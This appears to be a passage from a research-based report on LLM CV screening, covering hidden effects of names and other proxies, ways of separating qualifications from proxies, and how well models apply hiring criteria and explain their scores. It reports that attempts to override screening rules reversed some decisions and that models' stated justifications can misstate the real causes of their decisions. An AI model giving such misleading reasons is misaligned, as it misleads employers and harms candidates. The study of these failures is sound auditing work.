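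The search also found that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job that did not ask for Spanish. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed this. All the hiring tests used one software engineering job, and all seven models date from 2025, so the size of these effects in other jobs or in the frontier models of late 2026 is unknown.

More recent evidence on names is mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on invented CVs for 14 jobs in India. Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes had no significant effect on scores on average. Names associated with US racial and ethnic groups had a significant effect in only one of the four models, Nemotron-3-Ultra. The tests measured scores, not whether the written justifications mentioned names.

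### Why hiding names may not be enough

An employer who finds that names have a hidden effect might remove them from every CV. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on CVs without names, written for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each of 100 CVs, keeping the qualifications the same but varying the languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders.

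The models could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.97 for ethnicity. It fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed languages as well as the other details. Identifying gender depended on several clues together. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with volunteering and hobbies too.

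The details also affected outcomes. CVs suggesting Chinese or white men tended to do best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women tended to do worst. The two earlier studies found that models favoured women and Black candidates, so an employer can't correct for bias by assuming which groups a model favours. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotyped details, so their results show that the models can react to such clues but don't measure how much discrimination real applicants face.

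Colleges can reveal race too. When Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to otherwise anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing every such clue would leave little of the CV and could also lose facts that matter for the job.

Asking models for reasons doesn't reliably reduce differences in how they treat groups. When Tan and colleagues asked models to explain each decision briefly before giving it, the average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points when the models compared two CVs, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored CVs separately. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall pattern.

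Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal activations. They found the direction in which average activations differed between groups, then moved every activation to the midpoint along it. This brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5 points in every test. Scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. An employer can use the method without knowing which detail revealed the candidate's group, but needs access to the model's internals.

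### Separating qualifications from proxies

A difference between men's and women's scores can have several causes. If the men in a group of applicants have more experience, a model that rewards experience will score them higher on average. The model could also give higher scores to applicants with male names. US employment law treats these two causes differently, since an employer may be able to defend rewarding experience as necessary for the job.

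Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 invented CVs for five occupations to separate these effects. They used US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states would vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. Models scored each CV from 0 to 100. The method then splits the total effect of gender into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \text{through proxies} + \text{through qualifications}$$

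Proxies are the name and home state, and qualifications are education and years of experience. Let *S*(*q*, *p*) be the average score when gender is set to male, qualifications follow the pattern of group *q*, and proxies follow the pattern of group *p*, with *m* for men and *w* for women. The effect through qualifications is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(S(m,m)-S(w,m)\big)+\big(S(m,w)-S(w,w)\big)\Big]$$

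This is the average change in score when qualifications switch from the women's pattern to the men's, once with men's names and states and once with women's. The effect through proxies switches the names and states instead. For accountants scored by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the results were:

| Route | Men's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Direct | +5.3 |
| Through names and states | −6.2 |
| Through education and experience | +2.0 |
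| Total | +1.1 |

An auditor who saw only the total would find a small advantage for men and miss two much larger effects that nearly cancel out. It is doubtful that removing the effect of names and states would widen the men's advantage to the roughly 7 points the table implies, because the CVs did not state anyone's gender. Yu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to models inferring gender from details such as names, so hiding the names might shrink that effect too. The employer would have to rerun the model without names to find out.

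*PopResume* tests only decisions because its prompt forbade explanations. Its categories are still useful for interpreting a model's stated reasons. For example, "more experience" could be a truthful reason for a high score even when the candidate's name also affected the score.

### Scoring explanations against known effects

Changing one fact about a candidate can change others, just as a raise changed the borrower's debt. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created pairs of CV-style personal statements that reflect these knock-on effects. They wrote a causal model of how candidates' characteristics affect one another, in which gender influences a candidate's quality rating only through other factors, such as education and work experience.

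GPT-4o turned each set of characteristics into a statement, using an invented persona and a template based on a real personal statement. To make the counterfactual version, the researchers changed one characteristic and updated the others in the same three steps as for the borrower's raise. GPT-4o then wrote a new statement at temperature 0 with the same persona and template. The difference between a screening model's predictions for the two statements is the effect of the change, including its effects through the other characteristics.

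Toker and colleagues used these effects to score eight methods that estimate how much each characteristic matters. They did not score self-explanations, and they place free-text explanations outside the benchmark's scope. For CV screening, the best method looked for similar statements in which the characteristic already had the new value. It correctly ranked the effects of two changes 72% of the time. Having a language model edit the statement gave the correct ranking 52% of the time, roughly the same as guessing.

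Race was the third most influential characteristic for GPT-4o, after work experience and education, but neither the best method nor the editing method ranked it in the top three. An employer who replaced the model's own reasons with a computed explanation could therefore still miss race's influence.

### Whether screening models apply the stated criteria

Changing a criterion will have little effect if the model doesn't apply its criteria reliably. This is hard to test with real applicants because nobody knows for certain who was the better candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided the problem by constructing pairs in which one candidate had every qualification the other had, plus something more. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they used language models to write CVs that met every requirement, then removed required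 qualifications or added preferred ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, and many other models scored below 95%. The researchers also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race or gender. The right response was to decline to choose, but the models did not do this reliably. If a model has to choose between equally qualified candidates, any reason it gives about qualifications will be misleading.

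Roy and colleagues used a similar method with 210 CVs. After they removed three required qualifications, average scores fell in 93–100% of jobs, depending on the model, but the shortlisting rate fell in only 14–86% of jobs. For one software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted the weaker CV every time. A recruiter who asked the model only for a decision would not see the effect of the missing qualifications on its scores.

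The models also made mistakes about what the CVs contained. When they had to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, the weakest model detected the removed requirements in 26% of cases and the strongest in 87%. The intended ranking of the CVs was open to some dispute, as human reviewers agreed with it in about 80% of comparisons.

The audit also compared justifications with the CV. In all 93 cases where an attempt to override the screening rules reversed the decision, the justification contained a new error or contradiction. The same was true in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. An employer can catch such errors by checking each stated reason against the CV and the decision. As Roy and colleagues point out, this check can't establish what caused the decision. If the stated reason for a rejection is that the candidate doesn't know SQL, a database language,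 that reason may match the CV even if the model would have rejected the candidate with SQL skills too.

Such a check would miss the influence of CV order, for example. Each of the four models chose the stronger of two CVs much more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

### What a candidate can gain by filling a named gap

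The same experiment gives some idea of how useful feedback is to a candidate. These are the estimated changes in score, out of 100, for a mid-level software engineering job.

| Change to the CV | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove evidence of SQL (required) | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |
| Remove evidence of automated testing (required) | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
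| Add Docker, a deployment tool (preferred) | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

Learning SQL could gain a candidate who lacked it about 20 points with one model and about 4 with another. Learning Docker would add at most about 2 points with any model. Telling a candidate that they lack Docker could therefore be accurate but poor advice. Adding all three preferred qualifications raised the score in 64–100% of jobs, depending on the model, but raised the shortlisting rate in no more than 29% of jobs. Some of these CVs may have had little room to improve because the models already shortlisted them.

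An employer can measure these weights instead of asking the model for them. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy et al., 2026) used 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers, one for each possible combination of attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 projects. A simple weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores. The largest penalties were for too little experience and for having no completed projects on the platform, neither of which a candidate can fix by rewriting a profile. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, but the weights of other attributes differed between groups, so the same improvement could raise one candidate's score more than another's.

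The score depends only on the CV, so a candidate could gain the same points by adding "SQL" without learning it. That would be gaming the score, as would using software to generate GitHub activity.

No study appears to have followed candidates who changed a CV or gained a qualification on a screening model's advice and were then screened again. Roy and colleagues come close to testing the first step, but they chose the edits themselves instead of taking them from the models' feedback. An employer could fill part of this gap using past applications. It could ask the model what each rejected candidate lacked, add that to the CV, and screen the new version several times, each in a fresh conversation.
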